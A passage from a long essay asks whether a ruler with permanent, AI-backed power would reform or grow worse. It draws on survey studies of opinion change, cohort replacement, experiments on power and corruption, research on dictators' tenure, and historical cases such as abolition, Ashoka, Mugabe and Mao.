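Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using interviews from 2006 to 2014. One question was whether abortion should be legal for a woman who became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had changed their minds, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. About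 40% of the questions showed no lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5% of people. Using a different method, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, found that a model of settled views fitted the answers better in 71% of cases and a model of lasting change did in 16%.

Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or joining a party, lasted better than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends who expect to see her next week, but nobody notices if she changes her mind about inequality. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people and institutions may do more than the wish to be consistent to make a change last. If so, a ruler who changed his views after seeing a contradiction in his values might go back to the old ones within a month, unless he had asked his AI to remind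 him of the contradiction.

These interviews covered only four years for each person. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used surveys that had followed people for much longer, in one case for 36 years, and found lasting change on most questions. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the changes were small, about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. They studied 609 questions in five countries and attributed about a tenth of the lasting variation in people's answers to changes during the surveys, and the rest to differences that were there at the start.

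Small changes could still add up in someone who doesn't age. If a ruler moved 0.07 standard deviations every decade, always in the same direction, he would move seven standard deviations in a thousand years, further than almost anyone today is from the average. If the direction varied at random each decade, he would typically move only about 0.7, less than the usual difference between two strangers. No survey has run long enough to show which is more likely.

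Hardly any of the people in these surveys were trying to improve their values, so the results don't show that reflection fails when people try it, but they do suggest that reflection rarely happens by itself. Education doesn't obviously help. Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change played a smaller part among college graduates than among non-graduates on more than 80% of the American questions. Graduates may have settled their opinions earlier, and they also differ from non-graduates in age and class.

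### Societies change when the young replace the old

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because new generations with different opinions replace older ones. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. Suppose that everyone forms an opinion about divorce by the age of 20, never changes it and dies at 80. At first, 20% of adults of every age accept divorce. Then children start to grow up differently, and 80% of those who turn 20 from then on accept it. After 30 years, half of all adults belong to the new generations, so 50% of adults accept divorce. After 60 years, all adults do, so 80% accept it.

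Societies also change in other ways, but the replacement of older generations by younger ones matters a great deal. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) examined 283 survey measures of Americans' opinions and habits from 1972 to 2018. For 69% of them, the differences between generations were larger than the changes within generations. Generations also became more liberal over time on 48% of the measures and more conservative on 11%.

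Cohort replacement seems to matter most for subjects that people find hard to talk about. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) asked people in eight countries how hard others in their country would find it to discuss each of 56 survey questions. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the hardest in most countries. The harder a subject was to discuss, the more changes in opinion about it tended to come from new generations, though the effect was modest. This may be because people hold such views more deeply, or because they seldom hear anyone disagree.

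Many American adults did change their minds about gay marriage between 2006 and 2014, whereas support for legalising marijuana grew mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Kiley and Vaisey note that gay rights were constantly in the news, and that large numbers of people may change their views on a prominent issue when political leaders do. But a ruler has no political leaders above him to follow. *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase* found that adults of all ages also came to believe in climate change at similar rates over ten years of annual surveys, though this is a change in factual belief rather than in values.

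If rulers don't die, cohort replacement stops among the people whose values matter most. Their subjects' values could go on changing for centuries while the rulers kept the values of the 2030s. A ruling group could admit younger members, but it would probably choose ones who agreed with it. If people's views harden because their brains age, medicine that kept rulers' brains young might keep them as open-minded as students. It would help much less if views harden because people have built their lives around them. On several of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, including whether most people can be trusted, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30, which seems early for an ageing brain to be the main cause.

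### Does moral argument change what people do?

Professors of ethics spend their working lives on moral arguments, so if reflection makes people better, ethicists should be better than other professors. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. Ethicists had stricter opinions on some of these. For example, 60% of them thought it was wrong to eat beef or pork regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists reported eating meat from a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 38% of the whole sample.

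In a blog post, Schwitzgebel (2011) reported that ethicists didn't behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight matters. Their conduct matched their opinions best on voting and worst on giving to charity. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* describes an earlier study of 32 academic libraries, which found that recent ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable philosophy books. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) covers Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner's repeat of the survey in German-speaking countries. It had much the same result, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

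These comparisons can't show what the ethicists would have been like in another job. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good take up ethics, and studying it brings them up to the average. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who decides that everyone ought to give away a third of their income may look at what her colleagues give and feel she is doing well enough. A ruler would have few people to compare himself with, and he might judge himself against someone as bad as Stalin.

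Experiments on teaching are more encouraging. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. They also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. This fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and didn't change in the other. The same team found a similar fall in a second study, from 51% to 42%.

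The receipts covered weeks rather than years. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed students for three years after a 50-minute talk about meat, the climate and health, and found that they ate about 5.6 percentage points less meat throughout. The talk appealed partly to the students' own health, so moral argument may not explain the whole change. Schwitzgebel's team also couldn't tell whether their class had worked because of the argument, the video or the example of classmates who seemed convinced.

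A longer discussion can change opinions a great deal. In September 2019, America in One Room brought a representative sample of more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefings, discussed five national issues in small moderated groups, and questioned experts and politicians. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. A control group showed no comparable shift. The organisers later reported that the participants and the control group also voted differently in 2020, more than a year after the event.

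Argument can change people's opinions within days, as it did for the conspiracy theorists who debated an AI. It has less effect on what they do, and the best evidence that it has any comes from a case where people only had to order a different lunch. That may be fairly good news for a ruler's subjects, since looking after them would require little sacrifice from him. Giving up half the galaxies would be a much larger sacrifice, more like an ethicist giving away half her salary, so argument would be less likely to persuade him to do it.

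### Who ended slavery?

The arguments against slavery are far older than abolition, which is the usual example of a society reasoning its way to better values. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slave-owning in the fourth century, to little effect. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships for several years after his religious conversion. He left the sea in 1754 because of his health, and didn't attack the trade in print until 1788.

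By then he could join a movement that a small, mostly Quaker committee in London had started the year before. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and hundreds of thousands stopped buying West Indian sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Most of the petitioners had never met a slave and had nothing to gain, so this is strong evidence that moral argument can move large numbers of people, though they needed someone to organise them. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the campaign might easily never have happened, and that it owed a lot to Britain's wish to recover its reputation after losing its American colonies.

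Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once slavery was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the British campaign against the trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year for about sixty years. Economic interest therefore can't explain why Britain acted, though it explains a good deal about who resisted.

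Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In 1791, they rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. France abolished slavery in 1794, partly to win them over, and when Napoleon tried to restore it, they defeated his army and founded Haiti. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled at the end of 1831. An electoral reform in 1832 removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

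British slave owners had heard the arguments for decades, and few were persuaded. Parliament paid them £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and made most of the people it freed work for their former owners without pay for several more years. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many other countries abolished slavery under British pressure. The United States abolished it through a civil war. Argument seems to have been essential for winning over people with little at stake, but overcoming those with a lot to lose usually took votes, money or force.

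### Are the world's values converging?

If people everywhere were gradually discovering the same moral truths, national values should be converging. The World Values Survey, which has covered more than 100 countries since 1981, provides some evidence of such convergence. As societies industrialise and then shift to knowledge and services, people tend to become less religious and to care more about self-expression and less about survival. Nearly every government now claims to be democratic, which would have seemed strange two hundred years ago.

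But the same survey shows countries' values moving apart. Among 76 countries that took part more than once between 1981 and 2022, differences grew on 27 of 40 questions about values. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who said obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Tolerance rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but changed little in Asia and Africa. Countries in the same region tended to become more alike. The divergence has slowed since the early surveys.

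*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* offers a possible explanation. Higher wages let people divorce or live alone, so growing richer may affect such behaviour similarly everywhere. People don't need money to believe in God or value obedience, so their attitudes have more room to diverge.

Herd's theory that safety and wealth make people kinder is similar to a claim the political scientist Ronald Inglehart made about whole societies. The growth of tolerance in rich Western countries fits that claim. But people in those countries also had elections, a free press and neighbours who could criticise them, so we can't tell from the surveys whether wealth and safety would have had the same effect on someone who faced none of these.

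### Moral progress as evidence of moral truth

Some realists think the history of values is evidence that people have been discovering moral truths. Michael Huemer makes this case in "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016). Over the last few centuries, opinion in many countries has turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. On all of these seemingly separate issues, people have moved towards treating everyone as an equal and using less violence, which Huemer thinks is too consistent to be chance. In his account, a few people see the truth slightly better than others and push for reform, and the rest of society follows over generations.

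The consistency of these moral changes is stronger evidence if they happened independently. If twenty separate coins all land heads, the odds against it are about a million to one, so we should suspect that something is making them land that way, but if the coins are glued together, the odds are even. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that the moral changes were not independent. Liberal values may have spread in one wave from the countries that happened to industrialise first and win the big wars. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. Egalitarian societies may also do better economically once they depend on skilled workers, in which case the trend might end when AI does the work. Or countries may have adopted one another's values to keep the peace and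 make trade easier.

Modern people also judge progress by modern values, so history tends to look to them as if it has been leading up to their own views. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how different it can look to a total utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Prisons hold far more people than they used to. People who think the world has become morally worse in some way may keep quiet about it because their views are unpopular.

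Huemer could reply that some of these changes demanded too much sacrifice or were too widespread for imitation to explain, and that reformers often began as tiny minorities who risked a great deal by speaking. This counts against the idea that everyone merely conformed, since Britain's petitioners had nobody to imitate. But they shared a country, churches and newspapers, and it is hard to know how many such cases to count as independent. The growing gap between Australian and Pakistani values also makes the recent trend less uniform than Huemer's argument requires, although a realist can say that people in some countries are slower to see the truth.

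### When subjects have no power

MacAskill and Moorhouse also caution that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future rulers might create digital minds that served them willingly and never complained, even if their servitude was wrong. The caution matters more under a ruler with secure power, because ordinary people could still complain but, like the chickens, could do little to force a change.

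Strikes and boycotts would not hurt such a ruler, and no election would remove his allies from Parliament. He could quickly put down a revolt like Jamaica's, perhaps without hurting anyone. Huemer may be right about how people discover moral truths, but reformers usually had to win over a new generation before the law changed, and this ruler would never hand power to a new generation.

The ruler's subjects could still argue with him, if he let them. The history of abolition suggests that his response would depend on whether he had little to lose, like the British petitioners, or a lot, like the Jamaican planters. He wouldn't need anybody's labour, so he would give up even less by banning slavery than the petitioners, who gave up sugar. A few good arguments might be enough to persuade him on questions like that. But he would own more than all the planters put together, so like them he would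 have a strong motive to reject arguments for giving up his property.

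## What does holding power do to a person?

Holding power might also change a ruler's character without anyone arguing him into it. In the late 19th century, the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Herd instead thinks that competing for power makes people worse, and that holding it securely would make most of them better.

### Why past rulers can't settle it

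According to Acton, having power makes people morally worse, and having more of it makes them worse still. Herd's view is that the danger of losing power matters much more than the amount. Both claims fit the record of cruel kings, since no king was ever secure. They differ on a ruler with total power and no rivals, who should be worse than any king if Acton was right but should slowly improve if Herd is.

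Perhaps power doesn't change people, and ruthless people are just better at getting it. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* raises this possibility about Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the Turkish president, who seemed to many Turks to have changed from a man of the people into a tyrant. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by choosing leaders at random.

### Asking people to feel powerful

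In many experiments on power, researchers ask some people to remember or imagine having power, without actually giving them any, then compare them with people who have imagined being powerless. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had been thinking about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. In two further experiments, people who had been thinking about having power were also more likely to forget that others didn't know what they knew.

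These results may not hold up. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the work, which tested nearly 3,000 people and failed, finding a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between the groups, compared with 0.77 in the original. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the forehead task in person and online. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction, and the combined result was compatible with no effect.

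The psychologist Dacher Keltner argues that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with fewer inhibitions. According to Deseret News (2026), Keltner's book *The Power Paradox* describes how people gain influence by improving others' lives, then behave worse because of the privileges that come with it. *Power in mixed-sex stranger interactions* tested the theory by having male and female strangers tease each other. The person with more power was less inhibited and judged the other's emotions less accurately. Paul Piff, Keltner and colleagues reported in 2012 that people of higher status behaved more unethically. But status isn't the same as power, since a rich person may have no authority over anyone.

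### Leaders who could take the money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth money. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the follower's share by 20, or gain 50 by cutting the follower's share by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option that gave them 370 points and left the follower with 10. Some also had three followers instead of one.

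With one follower and three options, a leader had about a 39% chance of choosing a selfish option that shrank the total. The chance rose to about 60% with either more followers or more options, and to 78% with both.

In a second experiment, students said beforehand what a responsible leader ought to do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions, and gave 72 of them more power partway through. More power made leaders much more likely to break their own rule. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option, 81% of those with more power chose it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those with little power. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) describes a similar experiment, in which having more options led to more self-interested choices and having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less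 principled.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but power may not have changed their leaders' characters. In the second experiment, a leader with one follower could take an extra 50 points by leaving that follower with 10 points instead of 70. A leader with three followers could take the same 50 points and leave each of them with 50. A fourth option tripled what this leader could gain. A mildly selfish student might take more when leading three followers because each one loses less or because the prize is bigger.

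Either explanation is bad for a ruler's subjects, since he could take a galaxy from billions of people who would never notice it was gone. But the difference matters to Herd. A ruler who took things only because he wanted more might stop when he had enough, but one whose character had changed might not.

### Does power bring out what is already there?

Some psychologists think power makes people act more like themselves. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment to test whether power's effect depends on moral identity, which is how much being moral matters to a person's idea of who they are. Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity act more selfishly and made them less likely to notice that a decision had a moral side. It had the opposite effects on people with a strong moral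 identity.

Williams (2014), in *Serving the Self From the Seat of Power*, proposes that power makes people pursue their goals harder, so those with selfish goals behave more selfishly. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, adds that power frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on who has it.

Bendahan's team found less reason to rely on good character. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less at first, but there was no sign that extra power affected them less than others. Extra power did have a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. This finding about honesty and DeCelles's finding about moral identity could both be right, because the two traits were measured differently and feeling powerful is different from controlling other people's pay.

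Power would affect a mixed ruling group differently if it corrupted everyone than if it amplified the traits they already had. Suppose three rulers score +3, +1 and −1 for how much they care about other people, where a negative score means wanting to hurt them. If power corrupts them by lowering each score by two points, they end up at +1, −1 and −3, and two of the three are cruel. If it doubles each score instead, they end up at +6, +2 and −2. Two are kinder than before, but the third is crueller and the gaps between them have doubled.

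The choice of rulers would also matter more if power amplifies than if it corrupts. Replacing the −1 ruler with another +1 would improve the final total by four points instead of two.

Herd thinks secure power does something close to amplifying the values a ruler already has. Herd expects those values to become more coherent, which is very good if the ruler wishes people well on balance and very bad if he doesn't. Herd therefore disagrees with Acton mainly about the mildly kind ruler at +1, who falls to −1 if power corrupts and rises to +2 if it amplifies. Herd thinks most people are mildly kind in this way.

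### Leaders who couldn't lose their position

To test Herd's claim, researchers would have to vary how secure leaders are without changing how much power they have. Very few have done this. The closest tests are a series of experiments by Jon Maner and others, which Maner and Case describe in detail in *Dominance and Prestige*.

Each experiment put some people in charge of a group task and let them decide how to reward the others. The researchers told some leaders that nobody could replace them and others that the roles might change. A third set of participants worked in groups without a leader. Everyone also answered questions about their dominance motivation, meaning whether they liked giving orders and having authority.

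Maner and Mead, in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, found that leaders acted in their group's interests in most cases. But in one experiment, when leaders who liked authority and could lose their position learned that a group member was especially good at the upcoming puzzle, they made that person the timekeeper, where the skill was useless. In other experiments, such leaders threw out the skilled person and kept an inept one, or withheld most of the best clues from their own group. Leaders who liked authority just as much but held a secure position did none of this.

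Maner and Case contrast these results with Acton's saying and suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power does. This is nearly Herd's view, and the experiments are the best evidence for it. But the secure leaders behaved well because they had nothing to gain by hurting their group, so their behavior doesn't show that their characters improved.

The leaders in the Swiss experiments were also secure, since their followers didn't know who they were and could do nothing to them. Yet many took the money, and more did so as their power grew. The two sets of experiments suggest that security stops people from harming others out of fear, but not from harming them for gain. If that's right, Herd's optimism depends on abundance as well as safety, as Herd accepted in the debate with cousin_it.

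Workplace studies provide some evidence that fear of losing power makes people more selfish. In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) asked 159 Dutch supervisors whether they feared that subordinates were undermining them or wanted their job. They also asked one subordinate of each supervisor how self-serving the supervisor was. More fearful supervisors were rated somewhat more self-serving (a correlation of 0.28), and the correlation was 0.41 in a second study of 56 teams. Selfish bosses may have better reasons to fear their staff, so they also asked 387 American supervisors to imagine running a marketing team. Those who read that their staff were plotting against them expected to behave more selfishly than those who read that their staff supported them (average scores of 2.75 and 2.34).

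Some of the supervisors also read that their imaginary company was fiercely competitive. This went with more selfishness among those who felt threatened (2.88 compared with 2.62), but not among those who felt safe (2.28 compared with 2.40). The result supports Herd's emphasis on security, though these supervisors were only guessing what they would do. Wisse and her colleagues say that few studies have looked at how leaders behave when they might lose power.

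The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which leaders with a less legitimate claim to their position took more of the shared resources, and it treats weak legitimacy as another kind of threat. But if weak legitimacy makes people selfish for some other reason, a ruler who had seized the world would be prone to selfishness however safe he was.

Rulers who share power might not feel safe. *On keeping your enemies close* found that leaders with unstable power wanted to stay near a threatening member of their own group to keep watch on that person, but only when no rival group was present. Five people who jointly ruled the world would have no outside rivals to unite them. If any of them could push out the others, they might be in the same situation that made the leaders in these experiments behave badly.

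### From fifteen minutes to a thousand years

The first Swiss experiment took about fifteen minutes, and its leaders then went back to being students. It can show how someone responds to an opportunity, but hardly how power changes a person's character. If a ruler's concern for others grew or shrank by 1% a year, it would be vastly different after a thousand years, but an experiment lasting a morning, or even a year, would be very unlikely to detect the change.

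The supervisors in the Dutch studies had held power for longer, but the evidence about the effect of time is mixed. In the study of 159 pairs, people rated supervisors who had been in charge for longer as slightly more self-serving. In the study of 56 teams, where supervisors had held their positions for about six years on average, time in charge made no clear difference. None of these people had power like the ruler's, because they had bosses and laws to obey, and their staff could resign.

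Moving from managers to a ruler with secure power could change the result in either direction. Managers compete for budgets and promotions, which a ruler wouldn't need. But managers also work with people who can embarrass them, and some of their good behaviour may depend on that. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which powerful people tended to ignore advice and be overconfident. If a ruler did the same, he might hardly listen to the honest AI that Herd expects to improve him.

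### Safe people still compete for status

One reader of Herd and cousin_it's debate objects that many people today are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them. A dictator might worry too, and interfere with his subjects' culture and ideas to keep their opinion of him high. Herd agrees that social pressures would remain, but thinks they are far milder than the fear of being overthrown. Herd adds that the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want.

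How power affects a ruler depends on the kind of status he wants. Maner and Case distinguish wanting to command people from wanting their respect. In their experiments, leaders who wanted respect helped the group whether or not their position was secure. A ruler who wanted respect could want to be a hero to his subjects for thousands of years, and they might benefit greatly. But people who want respect also tend to want command, and the two motives correlate at about 0.3 to 0.65.

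Althaus says people might compete harder for status as scarcity declines, and this applies to members of a ruling group too. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by Anderson and Hildreth, who found that powerful people often let their egos get in the way of working together. In one experiment, students who had just held power over a partner had to collaborate with two others who had done the same.

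A ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him. Herd thinks this needn't do much harm, and doubts it would satisfy someone who wanted people's approval. It might satisfy someone who mainly wanted to be obeyed, and he would then not need to treat people well to earn their admiration.

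## Have long-serving rulers become better or worse?

Experiments on power last a few hours at most, but Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years. If power slowly improves or ruins people, it should have had time to change rulers like him. Political scientists have studied hundreds of such rulers. They can't measure a dictator's values, so they measure things like whom he promotes, how much he represses people and how fast the economy grows.

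### What changes with years in office

Most long-serving dictators gain more personal power over time. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz recorded eight signs of this for dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, such as whether the dictator personally controls the security services. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use these data in *Personalism in Dictatorships* to show that personal control rises quickly in a dictator's first years and more slowly after about twenty years. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) found that repression increases as power becomes more personal.

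*Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, studied leaders of 165 countries, including democracies, from 1970 to 2019. Between a leader's first and tenth years, freedom of assembly fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. The press became less free and torture more common, though a separate measure of state terror showed no clear change. These effects are small. Freedom of assembly was 1.2 standard deviations higher in countries whose leader depends on many supporters than in those whose leader depends on fairly few, a difference six times as large as the decline over a leader's first ten years.

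Two of these researchers, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, wrote *The Dictator's Handbook*, on which Habryka relies. They and Melnick explain the decline by supposing that a new leader doesn't yet know which of his supporters he likes and trusts. Let *a* be the share he would trust if he knew them well, and *q* the chance that he finds out any one of the others in a given year and replaces him. After *t* years, a supporter's chance of losing his place that year is:

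*r* = *q*(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)^*t* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)^*t*)

If *a* is 50% and *q* is 30%, *r* falls from 15% at the start to less than 1% after ten years. At first, supporters don't expect to keep their places for long, so the leader has to reward them well. Later they feel safe and want him to stay, so he can give them and the public less.

In this model, leaders treat people worse as they become more secure, which is the opposite of what Herd expects. But the model's leader wants only to keep power, money and the company of people he likes, so he has no kindness that security could bring out. Real leaders may have some kindness, and they were never completely secure. Still, if growing security made most leaders noticeably kinder, freedom should have increased the longer they stayed in office.

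Economies also tend to do worse under leaders who stay in power for a long time. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) looked at 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Each extra year in office lowered annual growth by about 0.13 percentage points, or 2.6 points after twenty years. There was no clear effect in oil-producing countries or in those with a long history as states. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with unusually slow growth were more common than chance would predict, but those with unusually fast growth were not, and they had mostly inherited that growth.

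How much power one person holds may matter too. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) report average growth of 1.37% a year in autocracies dominated by one person or a small elite, compared with 2.31% in those with stronger institutions. But the gap was clear in only three of their seven main comparisons, and it disappeared when they used an index that Geddes and her colleagues built from their eight signs.

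Slow growth doesn't mean that a ruler has become a worse person. In 2012, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that old dictators stop planning for the long term, or fall into a "disinformation trap" because nobody dares to tell them bad news. Their journal version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), adds a third explanation, a "winner effect" in which success changes the dictator's personality. We can't tell from growth figures which of these explanations is right.

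### The rulers who last are unusual

The dictators in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data stayed in power for about nine years on average, and half were gone within about five. Those who lasted thirty years may have been different from the others to begin with.

Suppose that 50 harsh rulers and 50 mild ones take office, and none of them becomes harsher or milder over time. Each year, 5% of the harsh ones and 15% of the mild ones lose power. After ten years, about 30 harsh rulers and 10 mild ones remain. The share of harsh rulers has risen from half to three-quarters, so it looks as if power has made rulers harsher, even though none of them has changed.

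Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each leader with himself in earlier years. When Melnick and colleagues did this, only the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant. So some leaders seem to become more repressive. Even this method could miss rulers who improve, if becoming gentler soon makes them lose power.

With economic growth, selection should work the other way. Treisman (2012) finds in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* that faster growth helps leaders stay in power. Leaders who last should therefore tend to have good economies, which makes it more striking that growth falls the longer they stay in office.

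### Ashoka after Kalinga

Averages can hide the rare ruler who changes. The most famous is Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BCE. In about 261 BCE he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast. In an edict carved on rocks around his empire, he said that 100,000 people were killed, 150,000 were deported and many more died. He also said that he was full of remorse, and that winning people over by *dhamma*, or right conduct, is the best kind of conquest. In other edicts he described medical care for people and animals, asked religious sects to respect one another, and reduced the slaughter of animals for the royal kitchen.

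Ashoka's new values changed how he ruled, but he gave up little of what he already had. He kept Kalinga, and no edict mentions sending the deported people home. In the edict where he expresses remorse, he also warns the forest peoples that he still has the power to punish them. He kept the death penalty too, but gave condemned prisoners three days' grace.

Nearly all the evidence from Ashoka's lifetime is what he wrote about himself. He had good reason to advertise his mercy, because he had a huge empire to keep quiet. He also left the edict about the war out of his inscriptions in Kalinga, where the war's victims lived. But ancient kings usually boasted about how many people they had killed, so his public confession is unusual. There is also no record that he fought another war of conquest, although he ruled for nearly thirty more years.

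Buddhist legends about Ashoka, written down centuries later, are less reliable than his own edicts. In the legends, he murders 99 of his brothers before he converts, but one of his edicts refers to his brothers' households as if they still existed. Buddhist writers had reason to exaggerate his early cruelty because it made his conversion more impressive. If he was never that cruel, his conversion is weaker evidence that a very cruel ruler can reform.

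Ashoka is still the best historical example of what Herd hopes for. He had no strong rival left in India, he had seen what his ambition did to people, and he had Buddhist teachers. He says in another edict that he made little effort during his first year or so as a Buddhist, and more after spending time with the monks. This sounds more like gradual reflection than a sudden conversion on the battlefield.

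### Mugabe and Mao

Robert Mugabe, by contrast, seems to have become worse. When he took office in Zimbabwe in 1980, he preached reconciliation with the white minority and built schools. By 2008 he had wrecked the economy, and his supporters were beating and killing opposition voters. Old age or decades of listening to flatterers might explain the change.

But his worst killings came early. In January 1983, when he was 58 and had been in office less than three years, he sent an army brigade into Matabeleland, where a rival party had its base. Over the next few years, government forces killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000. The campaign ended in 1987, when the rival party agreed to merge with his own. Political violence surged again in 2000, after he lost a referendum, and in 2008, after he came second in the first round of a presidential election. Threats to his power explain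 this timing much better than age or isolation. Ideology probably contributed, since he wanted a one-party state, which made any strong opposition party a threat.

This pattern supports Herd's view that fear makes rulers cruel. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model how this fear can reinforce itself. A ruler who represses his opponents has more to fear from losing power, because they may do the same to him. He therefore chooses loyal advisors over competent ones and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin note that Franco, the Spanish dictator, appointed competent reformers when he was old, in the late 1950s, but that repression in Spain had already fallen sharply by then.

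*Leader Tenure, Genocide, and Politicide During Civil War* (Uzonyi, 2022) finds that longer-serving leaders are more likely to try to destroy a whole ethnic or political group during a civil war. One example is Ne Win, who had led Burma for most of the time since independence when his army attacked the Rohingya in 1978. The Rohingya rebellion was weaker then than it had been earlier, so threat doesn't explain every atrocity. Uzonyi thinks long-serving leaders turn to mass killing because they have less room to bargain with rebels, rather than because power has made them crueller.

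Mao Zedong's failures are harder to blame mainly on poor information. Tens of millions of people starved during and after the Great Leap Forward, his 1958 campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farms. Officials helped cause the famine by exaggerating their harvests, much as officials in Ryazan exaggerated their meat production. But in July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter about what was going wrong. Mao dismissed Peng and started a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, and the famine continued for about two more years.

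Mao seems to have taken the letter as an attack on his leadership, and his faith in collective farming made it easier to reject. He might have been more willing to listen to an obedient AI, since he wouldn't have suspected it of wanting his job, but it would still have had to tell him that the project he believed in was killing people.

### Philosophers at court

A few rulers have had moral advice from leading thinkers of their time. In about 367 BCE, Plato went to Syracuse, in Sicily, to teach its young tyrant, Dionysius II. The main source is the *Seventh Letter*, which Plato may not have written. According to the letter, Dion, a relative of the tyrant, had arranged the visit, and the court was full of rumours that Dion wanted power for himself. Within about four months of Plato's arrival, Dionysius exiled Dion. Dionysius liked having Plato around and wanted Plato to think more highly of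 him than of Dion, but he avoided the long study that Plato thought necessary. When Plato returned several years later, Dionysius claimed to know the most important things already, and he later wrote a book on them.

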